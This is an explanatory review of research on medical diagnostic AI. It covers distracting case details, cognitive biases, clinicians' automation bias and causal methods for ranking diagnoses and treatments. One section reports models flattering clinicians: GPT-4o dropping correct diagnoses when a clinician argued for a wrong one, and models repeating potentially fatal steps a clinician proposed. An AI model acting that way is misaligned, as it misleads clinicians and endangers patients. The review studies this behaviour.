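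Hong and colleagues propose a method that looks for the sentence that most affects the model's answer, and blocks it only if the model's internal activity indicates that the sentence fits poorly with the rest of the case. In three models, this raised accuracy on the misleading questions by 17 to 23 points and lowered it on ordinary ones by about 2 points. The method would probably not help with the young man's trip, since recent travel to Nigeria fits a case of fever very well.

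A model can cope well with redundant material and still be swayed by a meaningful but misleading statement. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) found that padding a case with redundant material lowered GPT-5's score for extracting the important facts by only 2%. But when the patient said something that contradicted the test results, GPT-5 reversed 27% of the judgements it had previously got right, compared with 6% for DeepSeek. In one case, blood tests pointed to liver damage from alcohol, but GPT-5 dropped that diagnosis when the patient firmly denied drinking.

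### Why did GPT-4 pass a test of base rates?

People often ignore how common a disease is when they interpret a test result, an error called base-rate neglect. The models' preference for malaria looks like the same error, but GPT-4 avoided it almost entirely in an earlier experiment. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, wrote ten clinical scenarios, each in two versions that should expose a known bias in human judgement. GPT-4 answered as 500 invented clinicians. One scenario concerned a positive screening test for a virus, which is more likely to be a false positive where the virus is rare. GPT-4 corrected for false positives in 94% of its answers to one version and 93% to the other.

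GPT-4 showed bias in the other nine scenarios. One described a patient with chronic lung disease who was coughing up blood. According to Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, a news report on the study, GPT-4 listed pulmonary embolism as a possible diagnosis 100% of the time when the description began with the blood, but only 26% of the time when the same facts were given with the lung disease first.

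The order of facts still matters in newer models. *CLIMB* (2026) describes simulated consultations in which a patient has two equally severe diseases. GPT-5.6 was about twice as likely to find the disease whose signs came up first as the other, even though it had been instructed not to stop at one diagnosis.

These results are compatible because the tasks differ. The virus scenario gave GPT-4 the prevalence, which it then had to apply. In the contextual-cue cases, a model has to supply both the base rate and the strength of the evidence, and it may get these wrong even if it can do the arithmetic. Even when a question includes the numbers, success depends on how it presents them. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. It also cites evidence that both people and models do better with counts, such as "10 in every 1,000", than with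 percentages.

Models also don't simply prefer rare diseases. *MoBayes* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 as a diagnostician on 49 diseases and found that its performance fell sharply on the rarest third. The researchers attribute this drop to the model's training text, in which some diseases appear much more often than others. The finding agrees with the contextual-cue results for the 21 clear cases, where the models almost never chose the lure until a detail pointed to it.

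The training text may also explain why one detail has such a strong effect. People who write exam questions and case reports seldom mention a trip unless it matters. A fever after a trip to Nigeria usually turns out to be malaria in these texts, so a model that learned from them would have better grounds for choosing malaria in an exam than in a clinic. Clinicians know this convention too. In the contextual-cue study, medical students chose the lure 42% of the time, compared with 16% for doctors in training and 29% for senior doctors. This is at most weak evidence that exam habits play a part, because there were only eight students and they also had the least experience.

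### Does reasoning help?

Nadkarni and Omar switched off the reasoning that many current models write before they answer, so that all 22 models would run under the same conditions. The clinicians typically spent only about ten seconds on each question, so the comparison between people and models is reasonably fair. But it compares only quick answers, and a hospital could leave the reasoning on.

Reasoning helps models resist distracting sentences but does not remove the problem. Vishwanath and colleagues found that two reasoning models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were the most resistant of those they tested. Hong and colleagues compared the same small model, Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off and on. The worst-case distractions lowered its accuracy from 63% to 34% with reasoning off, and from 78% to 57% with reasoning on. In another example, a model wrote that a sentence about an aunt's parrot was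 a red herring, but still used it as a clue and got the question wrong.

Results for other kinds of bias are mixed. *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases*, a 2025 study, tested two open models with and without reasoning on 1,273 cases containing statements meant to trigger seven biases. Reasoning raised the odds of a correct answer about fourfold, but it did not consistently protect against bias and made one model more vulnerable to several kinds. Showing the models examples of biased answers worked much better than a general warning. In *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios*, one reasoning model avoided six of ten biases, but its recommendations were inflexible. The models' answers also differed significantly from those of 2,507 physicians in all ten scenarios.

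Ordinary exams can't settle the question because scores are already high. Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, found that GPT-5.2 correctly answered 94.8% of British postgraduate exam questions in its quick mode and 97.2% in its reasoning mode. Those questions had no misleading details added. None of these experiments repeated the contextual-cue test with reasoning on, so they do not show how much of the 59% would remain.

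Reasoning can also give a model more opportunity to build on a wrong idea. In one of the blood-cancer cases from Braitsch and colleagues, the patient was taking co-trimoxazole and valaciclovir. In its written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 inferred an HIV infection from the two drugs, although doctors also prescribe both to prevent infections in people being treated for lymphoma. The model then focused on Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV, for the whole first round and missed the more likely diagnosis, a return of the patient's lymphoma.

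## Do clinicians notice when the listed factors mislead?

A misleading list of factors does less harm if the clinician reading it notices the problem. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic open to review so that clinicians can catch such problems, according to Malcom and Smith's University of Michigan news article, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Researchers at the university tested whether clinicians do catch them.

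### Models built to be wrong

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. An online survey described nine patients with acute respiratory failure. Participants saw each patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause.

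Clinicians assessed the first two cases without a model so that the researchers could measure their unaided accuracy. The next six cases came with a model's estimates, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis* describes three biases, and each participant saw one of them.

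| Disease | When the biased model always gave a high likelihood | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | The patient was 80 or older | Context |
| Heart failure | The patient's body mass index was 30 or more | Cause, in some patients |
| COPD | The X-ray had gone through a particular image filter | Care-process feature |

About half the participants also saw an explanation, a heatmap laid over the X-ray to show which areas had most influenced the model.

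| What the clinician saw | Change from the initial accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 points |
| Sound model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased models. The 95% confidence interval for that recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have had no effect or may have recovered more than half of the loss. The Hospitalist reported that most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have. The planted biases pushed clinicians towards this error.

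The researchers had expected the heatmaps to reveal which models were biased. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the highlighted areas were unrelated to the disease. In patients over 80, for example, the heatmap highlighted low bone density. To catch the error, a clinician had to realize that a bright patch over bone meant the model was responding to age, and then decide that age alone could not justify such a high estimate.

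A written list would remove the first of these steps, because it would print "age 84". But it might make the second step harder. Pneumonia is more common in old age and obesity raises the risk of heart failure, so a clinician who saw "body mass index 34" at the top of a heart failure list would probably think it sensible, and only the image filter would look strange. The trial did not test written lists. Its participants were also answering a web survey and were younger than the average clinician, so it can't show how often doctors on a ward would miss such errors.

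### More agreement, right or wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. The clearest measurement in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

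An explanation should help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured the two effects separately. Plain-language explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The study found no sign that the explanations helped participants tell good advice from bad.

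Explanations can improve decisions on average while making them worse for some patients. Suppose people decide correctly whenever they follow right advice or override wrong advice. Those percentages would then mean that explanations raise correct decisions from 67% to 71% when the model is right 90% of the time, but lower them from 46% to 45% when it is right 20% of the time. The same model could be right for 90% of all patients but only 20% of those over 80, and a study that reported only the overall figure would conclude that the explanations had helped.

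AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a chest imaging study, published in August 2026, in which better explanations from a language model made readers less likely to reject its correct suggestions but also more likely to accept its incorrect ones. Expertise gave readers some protection.

References to medical literature have a similar effect. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each. After answering each question, they saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

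| Situation | No source seemed supportive | At least one source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopted the model's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The second row is based on 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supportive sources at random. Physicians who already found the model's answer persuasive may have judged its sources more generously, even though they were instructed to judge the two separately. This could explain some of the fall from 92% to 35%. But the pattern is still what one would expect if people used citations as a signal to agree.

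*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes a more encouraging clinician study in which explanations improved overall performance, counting both agreement with correct recommendations and rejection of incorrect ones. It also links over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that people found highly reassuring.

The effect of explanations seems to depend on the reader's expertise. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. In dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues, described in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced primary care physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Both results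 would make sense if people who know less rely more on explanations, which helps them when the model is right and hurts them when it is wrong.

The form of the explanation may matter too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found mixed results for attribution methods, which include heatmaps and ranked factors, and more consistently positive results in 11 studies of explanations based on examples or contrasts. One of these studies presented the evidence for and against a diagnosis and another showed similar past cases, but they had only 10 and 16 participants. The strongest study, with 118 participants, compared heatmap-style explanations with images altered so that the model's answer would change. The altered images did better on trust and satisfaction, but people can be satisfied with an explanation that misleads them.

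### From a listed factor to a story about the patient

CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, describes how a clinician might misread a factor that looks sensible. In its example, software warns that a patient may have sepsis and lists low blood pressure as the leading factor. The clinician naturally concludes that sepsis caused the low blood pressure and that treatment is urgent.

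The software has shown only that the model's output was higher with this blood pressure than it would have been with a more typical one. The clinician supplied the rest of the explanation, using an illness script in which infection lowers blood pressure. That explanation may be true, but bleeding, a new medication or a large pulmonary embolism can also lower blood pressure, and the item would look the same on the screen. If the patient were the woman with the new knee, a doctor who accepted the sepsis explanation might stop looking for a clot.

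CHAI contrasts this with a brain scan in which a model correctly detected a tumour but relied on the patient's eyeball. Nobody would think the eye had caused the tumour, so the explanation exposes the flaw. A clinician who sees low blood pressure listed gets no such warning, because it fits what they already know about sepsis.

*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) argues that clinicians find it hard not to read explanations causally, which can lead to two opposite mistakes. Factors that agree with a clinician's beliefs reinforce them, while factors that conflict with clinical knowledge may lead the clinician to wrongly dismiss the model. For example, the model that predicted clots from an appointment at the knee clinic was accurate as long as every patient who had the operation got an appointment, but a doctor who saw "clinic appointment" at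 the top of the list might ignore the warning. A factor's plausibility is therefore a poor test of whether the prediction is right.

### Which information changed decisions in sepsis care?

Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) observed how doctors reason with this kind of information in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*. They first followed six intensive care teams on their morning rounds and interviewed some of the clinicians. They then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud while planning treatment for four complicated sepsis cases. The doctors had to decide whether to give fluids, diuretics (which remove fluid) or vasopressors (which raise blood pressure). In three of the cases, they also saw a screen with information drawn from the records of similar past patients.

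| Information on the screen | Typical effect on the doctor |
|---|---|
| Features the patient shared with similar patients | None that the researchers could observe |
| Features that set the patient apart | Looked again at conflicting evidence |
| The mention of a treatment | Considered that treatment |
| Few earlier doctors had chosen the same plan | Sometimes dropped the plan |
| Predicted risks that differed between treatments | Chose between plans already in mind |

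The first row is closest to a conventional list of top factors. Such a list mostly repeats what the doctor has already seen in the chart, which may be why it had no effect. The unusual features had more effect. For one patient, the screen flagged a history of heart valve disease, a reason to be careful with fluids, although a recent scan had found no current valve problem. Four of the five doctors who saw the flag spent extra time on the contradiction, decided the valve problem had resolved, and concluded that the patient could take more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave this patient more than a litre.

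Just mentioning a treatment also had a strong effect on whether doctors considered it. In another case, 12 of the 19 doctors whose screen mentioned diuretics considered them, and nine of those 12 prescribed them. Of the six doctors who had no screen, one considered them.

Some doctors came up with their own explanations for surprising results. One saw on the screen that similar patients had done best without fluids or vasopressors. After some confusion, the doctor suggested that a sedative, rather than severe sepsis, might be keeping the patient's blood pressure low, and planned to give some fluid and then stop treatment if the patient improved. The explanation was reasonable, but nothing on the screen supported it. Doctors tend to stop treating patients who are already recovering, and that alone could explain why untreated patients did best.

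The think-aloud study had no agreed right answers, so it shows how information changed decisions but not whether it improved them. A follow-up experiment by Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, used expert ratings as a standard. Five sepsis experts rated every possible treatment for six complex cases before 228 critical care physicians were given the same cases. The model's advice was often poor in these cases.

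| Advice shown | Chose an optimal treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The researchers had thought less prescriptive advice might protect doctors from bad recommendations, but the single recommendation did best. Its lead was statistically significant over advice on which options to avoid, but not over no advice.

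The physicians showed some automation bias. They chose the exact plan the model recommended in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when they had no advice, and the increase was about the same whether the plan was good or poor. But when the recommended plan was poor, they often chose a similar one, such as a little more fluid, and these adjusted plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further from the recommendation. A few physicians wrote that a recommendation they disagreed with had made them reassess the patient.

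This result is more hopeful than that of Jabbour and colleagues, perhaps because the clinicians had to judge something different. An intensive care doctor has chosen fluids and vasopressors many times and can recognise a dose that seems too high, but very few doctors have practice in judging why a model produced a number.

### The clinician's reasons can change the model's answer

Clinicians can also influence a language model's answers. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model answered from the case alone, then again after seeing a clinician's possible diagnoses and next steps. The instructions still told it to make its own analysis.

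The models were 20.4 percentage points more likely on average to include the right diagnosis when they were given an expert's list, which contained it. Some of this gain may come from copying the list. When the clinician's list left out the right diagnosis, the models became 5.4 points less likely to include it. GPT-4o became 29.8 points less likely, while Gemini 3 Pro with its reasoning set to high was unaffected.

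The misleading clinician also proposed harmful next steps, some of which expert raters thought could lead to death. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of these potentially fatal steps in at least one of 20 runs, but only 5.3% in more than half of the runs. Keeping only the steps that a model recommends in more than half of its runs would therefore remove most of the potentially fatal steps it repeats. The same filter kept 73.1% of the helpful steps that an expert had proposed.

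A list of factors can lead a doctor to count the same evidence twice. A doctor might write that the woman with the new knee probably has an embolism because of her recent surgery, and then ask a model for the main risk factors. If the model ranks surgery first, the doctor may take this as a second opinion when it partly repeats the doctor's own note. Similarly, a model that uses a D-dimer order repeats the suspicion of the doctor who ordered the test. Lopez and colleagues measured diagnoses and next steps, not lists of factors, but there is no obvious reason why lists would be immune.

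Arguing with the model isn't a reliable check either. GPT-4o abandoned its wrong answer every time a clinician argued for the right diagnosis, but it also abandoned its right answer 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the clinician was right. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering gave up a right answer only about 6% to 7% of the time, but they accepted a valid correction in only 26% to 28% of cases.

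Lopez and colleagues suggest that clinicians ask for the model's view before giving their own, at least with models that agree easily. In the three models they tested, adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning also recovered the lost diagnoses and kept the benefit of expert input.

### Should software show its reasons at all?

*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* concludes that explanations are the wrong basis for trust. Developers should instead show that a model predicts accurately in new patients and that using it improves decisions. Doctors already accept many treatments on evidence that they work, without fully knowing how. On this view, the heatmaps in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues gave false reassurance, and the biased models needed better testing before anyone used them.

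The usual reply is that the asthma error in the pneumonia models was found only because researchers could read a rule that one of the models had learned. Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed it. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives another example. Deasy and colleagues built a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from many recorded items, and a closer look showed that a priest's visit strongly predicted imminent death. The prediction could be accurate for years and then fail if the hospital changed how it arranged religious visits.

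This reply is convincing about developers but much less so about clinicians at the bedside. The pneumonia researchers already knew that asthma is dangerous, and they were examining a whole model before any patient depended on it. The clinicians in the heatmap experiment had to diagnose a single patient with one image in front of them. A hospital could require specialists to inspect a model this way without showing the ranked list to doctors.

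Even developers can't rely on explanations to find a model's errors. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* mentions research in which explanations were ineffective at finding spurious correlations. Such errors can also be found without reading the model. The language model that audited 24 flawed prediction models found nearly all the flaws by querying them from outside. The asthma case shows that inspecting a model can reveal errors that ordinary validation misses, but it doesn't show that a heatmap or a SHAP list is enough to find them.

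Relying on doctors to discover a model's faults through experience would also be unwise. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a 2026 report of experiments with physicians, found that they struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. The experiments were much simpler than clinical practice, and participants may have assumed that someone had already validated the system, as doctors in a hospital often would.

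A doctor at the bedside still needs to know whether a model's inputs reflect a colleague's suspicion that the patient has the condition. A short note saying that a sepsis score counts antibiotic orders would be enough, without ranking any factors.

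## Can a system rank causes instead of correlates?

A note that a sepsis score counts antibiotic orders helps a doctor interpret the score, but it doesn't show what made the patient ill or which treatment would help. Researchers have proposed two calculations that come closer to answering those questions. One ranks diseases by how many of the patient's symptoms each would explain, and the other estimates the patient's risk with and without a particular treatment. Both require knowledge about causes that patient records do not contain.

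### Which disease explains the symptoms?

Suppose an elderly smoker has chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema, a form of lung damage, is common among elderly smokers, so software that ranks diseases by probability may put it near the top. But emphysema is unlikely to have caused these symptoms, and a good doctor would suggest something like angina, which is chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart. *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2020) uses this example to argue that a diagnosis should identify the diseases most likely to have caused the patient's symptoms.

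They want a disease's score to rise in proportion to its probability, to be zero if the disease cannot cause any of the symptoms, and to be higher if it explains more of them. Probability alone meets only the first requirement. Their score, expected disablement, meets all three. It is the number of the patient's symptoms that would disappear, on average, if someone cured the disease:

```
expected disablement of D = Σ  N(S′) × P(S′ | E, do(D = absent))
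                            S′
```

E is the evidence about the patient. S′ is a set of symptoms the patient might have had without the disease, and N(S′) is the number of actual symptoms missing from that set. The sum runs over every possible S′.

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Here, do(D = absent) means that someone removes the disease and changes nothing else that led to the symptoms. This is different from looking at people who don't have the disease, because they may also differ in other ways.

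An earlier version of the paper, *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019), describes a three-step way to calculate such a probability. The software uses the symptoms to infer what probably happened in this patient, including causes that nobody recorded. It then removes the disease and works out which symptoms would remain.

In an invented example, 4,000 of 10,000 elderly smokers have emphysema and 500 have angina, and neither disease makes the other more likely. Angina triggers chest pain in 75% of people who have it and nausea in 25%. In this example, emphysema triggers neither symptom. Other causes trigger each symptom in 20% of all 10,000 people.

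Chest pain therefore affects 80% of people with angina. In 60% of them, angina is the only trigger (0.75 × 0.8), and in the other 20% something else would have caused the pain anyway. Curing angina would remove the pain in three-quarters of those with the pain (60 out of every 80). The same calculation for nausea gives a half. Among the 10,000 smokers, 540 have both symptoms.

| Among the 540 smokers with both symptoms | Emphysema | Angina |
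|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 216 (40%) | 160 (30%) |
| Would lose their chest pain if cured | 0 | 120 |
| Would lose their nausea if cured | 0 | 80 |
| Expected disablement | 0 | 200 / 540 = 0.37 |

Emphysema ranks first by probability, but angina ranks first by expected disablement.

### Comparison with doctors

Richens and colleagues tested the idea with an existing model of hundreds of diseases, risk factors and symptoms. They ranked its diseases by probability, by expected disablement, and by a related score called expected sufficiency, which counts the symptoms that would remain if someone removed every other cause. Of the 1,671 written cases in the test, each of 44 doctors diagnosed at least 50, listing as many possible diseases as they wished, 2.58 on average. For each case, the software's list had to be the same length as the doctor's.

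| Ranking | True disease on the list | Doctors equalled or beaten, of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 71.40% | |
| By probability | 72.52% | 23 |
| By expected disablement | 77.22% | 33 |
| By expected sufficiency | 77.26% | 33 |

All three software rankings used the same disease model, so the gain of nearly five percentage points came only from how the researchers queried it. The gain was smaller when the software could name only one disease, with the causal ranking 2.5% more accurate. When the software could name more than five, the causal ranking missed the correct disease about 30% less often. Mistakes like the one about emphysema therefore seem to have affected the lower places on the list more than the first.

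The comparison with doctors is less reliable than the comparison between rankings. The cases were invented, and their writers matched symptoms to the disease model where possible, but the doctors also saw free-text notes that the software did not receive. All three researchers worked for Babylon Health, a company that sold diagnostic software. The article listed this affiliation but declared no competing interests until an *Author Correction* (2021) changed that statement.

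Expected disablement ranks diseases as causes of symptoms, but similar reasoning could rank the causes of a disease. In the invented example from the discussion of the Table 2 fallacy, 1 person in 1,000 gets a clot without any risk factor, oestrogen adds 1.5 and a knee replacement adds 10. If the woman with the new knee is not obese, her risk was 12.5 in 1,000. If the causes act independently, there is an 80% chance that she would not have had her clot without the operation (10 / 12.5), and a 12% chance that she would not have had it without the oestrogen. Her pulse and the D-dimer order would score zero. A clinician might expect this list under the heading "top causes", but it depends on correct measurements of each cause's effect.

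### Later attempts

The later paper *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reverses the question by having language models edit a finding in a case and measuring how much their confidence in each diagnosis changes. Several copies of a model, acting as different specialists, then discuss the results. The method had the highest average accuracy across three collections of cases for all seven models tested. Its gain over asking for step-by-step reasoning ranged from 2.2% for one small model to 13.2% for another.

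The edits show which findings a model relies on. If a model has learned that an appointment at the knee clinic predicts clots, deleting the appointment will lower its confidence in a clot, even though the appointment doesn't cause clots.

In *A tutorial on discovering and quantifying the effect of latent causal sources*, Barbero-Mota, Strobl and colleagues (2025) describe a way to look for causes in the records themselves. Software splits the records into patterns that vary independently of one another, which the researchers treat as traces of hidden causes. They then train a model to predict a disease from these patterns and rank the patterns by SHAP value. In the subscription simulation, SHAP recovered the true effect of the regional economy because the economy varied independently of everything else. This method is meant to create the same conditions.

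Applied to patients with lung nodules, it recovered 92% of the established causes of lung cancer. Of the 20 patterns that best predicted cancer, six matched recognised causes, ten had some support in the literature, and four had no support but seemed plausible enough to investigate.

Some features still reflected the care process. In a study of lupus, an autoimmune disease, one predictive pattern came from a billing code for a rare eye condition. Clinicians used the code to justify eye checks for people taking hydroxychloroquine, a common lupus drug. The causal models also predicted no better than ordinary ones on similar patients. Barbero-Mota and colleagues say the real aim is to find stable explanations, but they acknowledge that nobody has a list of true causes to check the unfamiliar ones against.

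### Three ways to mishandle past treatment

Doctors also want to know what will happen if they treat a patient. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, examine three common ways developers of prediction models handle treatments that patients in the data had already received. Each has what the paper calls a causal blind spot.

Some developers include treatment as an input. The PREDICT model, built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease over five years. In one example, it estimates an 11% risk for a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure tablets. If the user changes only the entry for the tablets, the estimate drops to 8%. This is not a reason for her to stop taking them. The difference is probably due to confounding: people take the tablets because they have had high blood pressure, which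 raises their risk, and the model did not include past episodes of it.

A related error arises when the inputs include a consequence of the treatment or habit. In a model of COVID-19 deaths built from 17 million British records, current smokers appeared to have a lower risk. The model also adjusted for lung disease, which smoking can cause, and this hid part of smoking's harm. The developers warned against interpreting the result causally, but van Geloven and colleagues report that French policymakers nearly left smokers out of measures to shield vulnerable people.

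Other developers use only patients who received the treatment, or only those who did not. A review found 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 included only patients who had been put on the machine, yet 11 aimed to help doctors decide whether to start it. Such a model can't show how a patient would do without ECMO. The patients in these studies may also differ from those for whom the decision is still open, because doctors had already chosen them for the machine.

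The remaining option is to ignore treatment. British family doctors decide who should take statins using QRISK3, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Its developers ignored statins that people started during those ten years. A patient may therefore appear to be at low risk because similar people later took statins. A doctor who withholds statins because the risk looks low could remove what kept it low. The low risk of pneumonia patients with asthma was misleading in the same way.

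### Risk under each treatment option

Van Geloven and colleagues want models that support treatment decisions to make predictions under intervention, meaning separate estimates of the patient's risk if she takes the treatment and if she doesn't. In Pearl's notation, these are

```
P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1), X)   and   P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0), X)
```

where Y = 1 means that the bad outcome occurs, A is the treatment and X is what the doctor knows about the patient. An ordinary model gives P(Y = 1 | A = 1, X), the risk among similar patients who happened to receive the treatment.

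An invented example reproduces the PREDICT figures and shows how much the two kinds of estimate can differ. In it, 1,000 women match on every input to a model. Half have a history of high blood pressure, which the model does not include, and most of that half take the tablets.

| History of high blood pressure | On tablets: women and events | Not on tablets: women and events |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 400 women, 50 events (12.5%) | 100 women, 16 events (16%) |
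| No | 100 women, 5 events (5%) | 400 women, 24 events (6%) |
| All | 500 women, 55 events (11%) | 500 women, 40 events (8%) |

The tablets lower the risk in both rows, but the women who take them do worse overall because most of them have the dangerous history. To estimate the risk under intervention, researchers can average over the history L in the same proportions for both options:

```
P(Y = 1 | do(A = a), X) = Σ  P(Y = 1 | A = a, X, L) × P(L | X)
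                          L
```

Half the women have the history. If all 1,000 took the tablets, the risk would be half of 12.5% plus half of 5%, or 8.75%. If none did, it would be half of 16% plus half of 6%, or 11%. The tablets therefore lower the average risk by about 2 percentage points, although they appear to raise it by 3 in the ordinary model. If a doctor knows a woman's history, it becomes part of X and she gets the estimate from her own row.

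A screen could use such estimates to rank the available options by how much each would lower the patient's risk. For the woman with the new knee, the useful comparison next week is between her risk of another clot if she continues the oestrogen and her risk if she stops. Her operation would affect both estimates, but the screen would not list it as an option.

### Assumptions that routine data can't confirm

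Both proposals need a correct causal diagram, also called a causal graph. Experts usually supply the graph because data alone cannot determine it, as *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026) notes. For example, the knee clinic's records would have looked the same whether the operation led to the appointment or the surgeon's decision led to both. Doctors and epidemiologists specified the probabilities by hand for the disease model that Richens and colleagues used.

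The second assumption is that nobody has left out a confounder. If a hospital had never recorded the women's history of high blood pressure, only the bottom row of the table would remain. A drug that really raised the risk from 8% to 11% would produce the same row. More patients of the same kind would not help tell the two situations apart.

There must also be enough comparable patients under each option, which researchers can partly check by counting. If doctors had given tablets to every woman with the history, the count of untreated women in that row would be zero. The records would then contain no information about how those women would do without tablets, so any estimate would be extrapolation.

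Expected disablement needs further assumptions about how causes combine. The test used a noisy-OR model, which assumes that each disease triggers a symptom independently and that no disease suppresses one. Diabetes can violate the second assumption, because it can damage nerves and dull the pain of angina. Nobody can check the answer for an individual patient either, because no patient can be observed both with and without the disease at the same time.

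Randomised trials remove confounding between the treatment groups, and van Geloven and colleagues say that they are the only source from which purely predictive methods can estimate risk under each treatment option. But trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patient. To use routine records instead, researchers need data on the confounders, which may change over time, and the dates when patients started and stopped treatment. Some records cannot support the estimate. For features that AI extracts from health records, *Information Set Emulation* (2026) recommends checking whether a feature suits its causal role before testing whether it improves the estimate.

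### Can language models reason about causes?

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about causes and effects, so it might supply some of the missing knowledge. *Expert-Guided g-computation* cites earlier work in which language models correctly judged whether one variable causes another from the names alone. Working out what follows from familiar causes is a different ability from recalling them, and researchers have tried to test it too.

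In *Evaluation of Causal Reasoning for Large Language Models in Contextualized Clinical Scenarios*, Bhasuran, Prosperi and colleagues (2025) wrote 99 questions about eight common blood tests. A third were about associations, a third about interventions and a third about what would have happened otherwise. For example, one question was how a 61-year-old woman's raised HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, would change within seven months if she quit smoking. Another was whether it would be the same if she had never smoked.

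Four medically trained raters judged the answers of GPT-o1 and a small Llama 3.2 model. On a summary scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, GPT-o1 scored 0.80 and Llama 0.73.

| Type of question | GPT-o1 | Llama 3.2 | Answers most raters accepted, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 0.75 | 0.72 | 45 of 66 |
| Intervention | 0.84 | 0.70 | 60 of 66 |
| What would have happened otherwise | 0.84 | 0.69 | 54 of 66 |

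The models scored higher on predicting the effect of an intervention than on recognising an association, probably because the intervention questions had familiar answers. A model that has learned from health websites that quitting smoking is good for people can say that blood sugar will fall without working out the effect. The published figures are also inconsistent. GPT-o1's specificity is 0.93 in the abstract but 0.70 in the results table.

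*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) builds on these laboratory questions but would score the answers differently. A response would get no extra credit for a claim about what might have happened, and it would get the lowest mark for an unsupported causal claim that distorts the conclusion, even if nobody had asked about causes.

In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) tried to test separately what models know and whether they use it. They gave six models short results from clinical trials and asked whether a claim followed from them. In one item, 8 of 20 wounds had healed 14 days after treatment with a cream, and the claim was that the cream speeds healing. The result can't show that, because there was no comparison group. To check the models' knowledge, the researchers also asked them directly whether such a result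 proves that a treatment works.

| Model | Causal claims, direct answer | Causal claims, step-by-step reasoning | Knowledge check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 73% | 97–99% |
| o3 | 73% | 72% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 24% | 100% |
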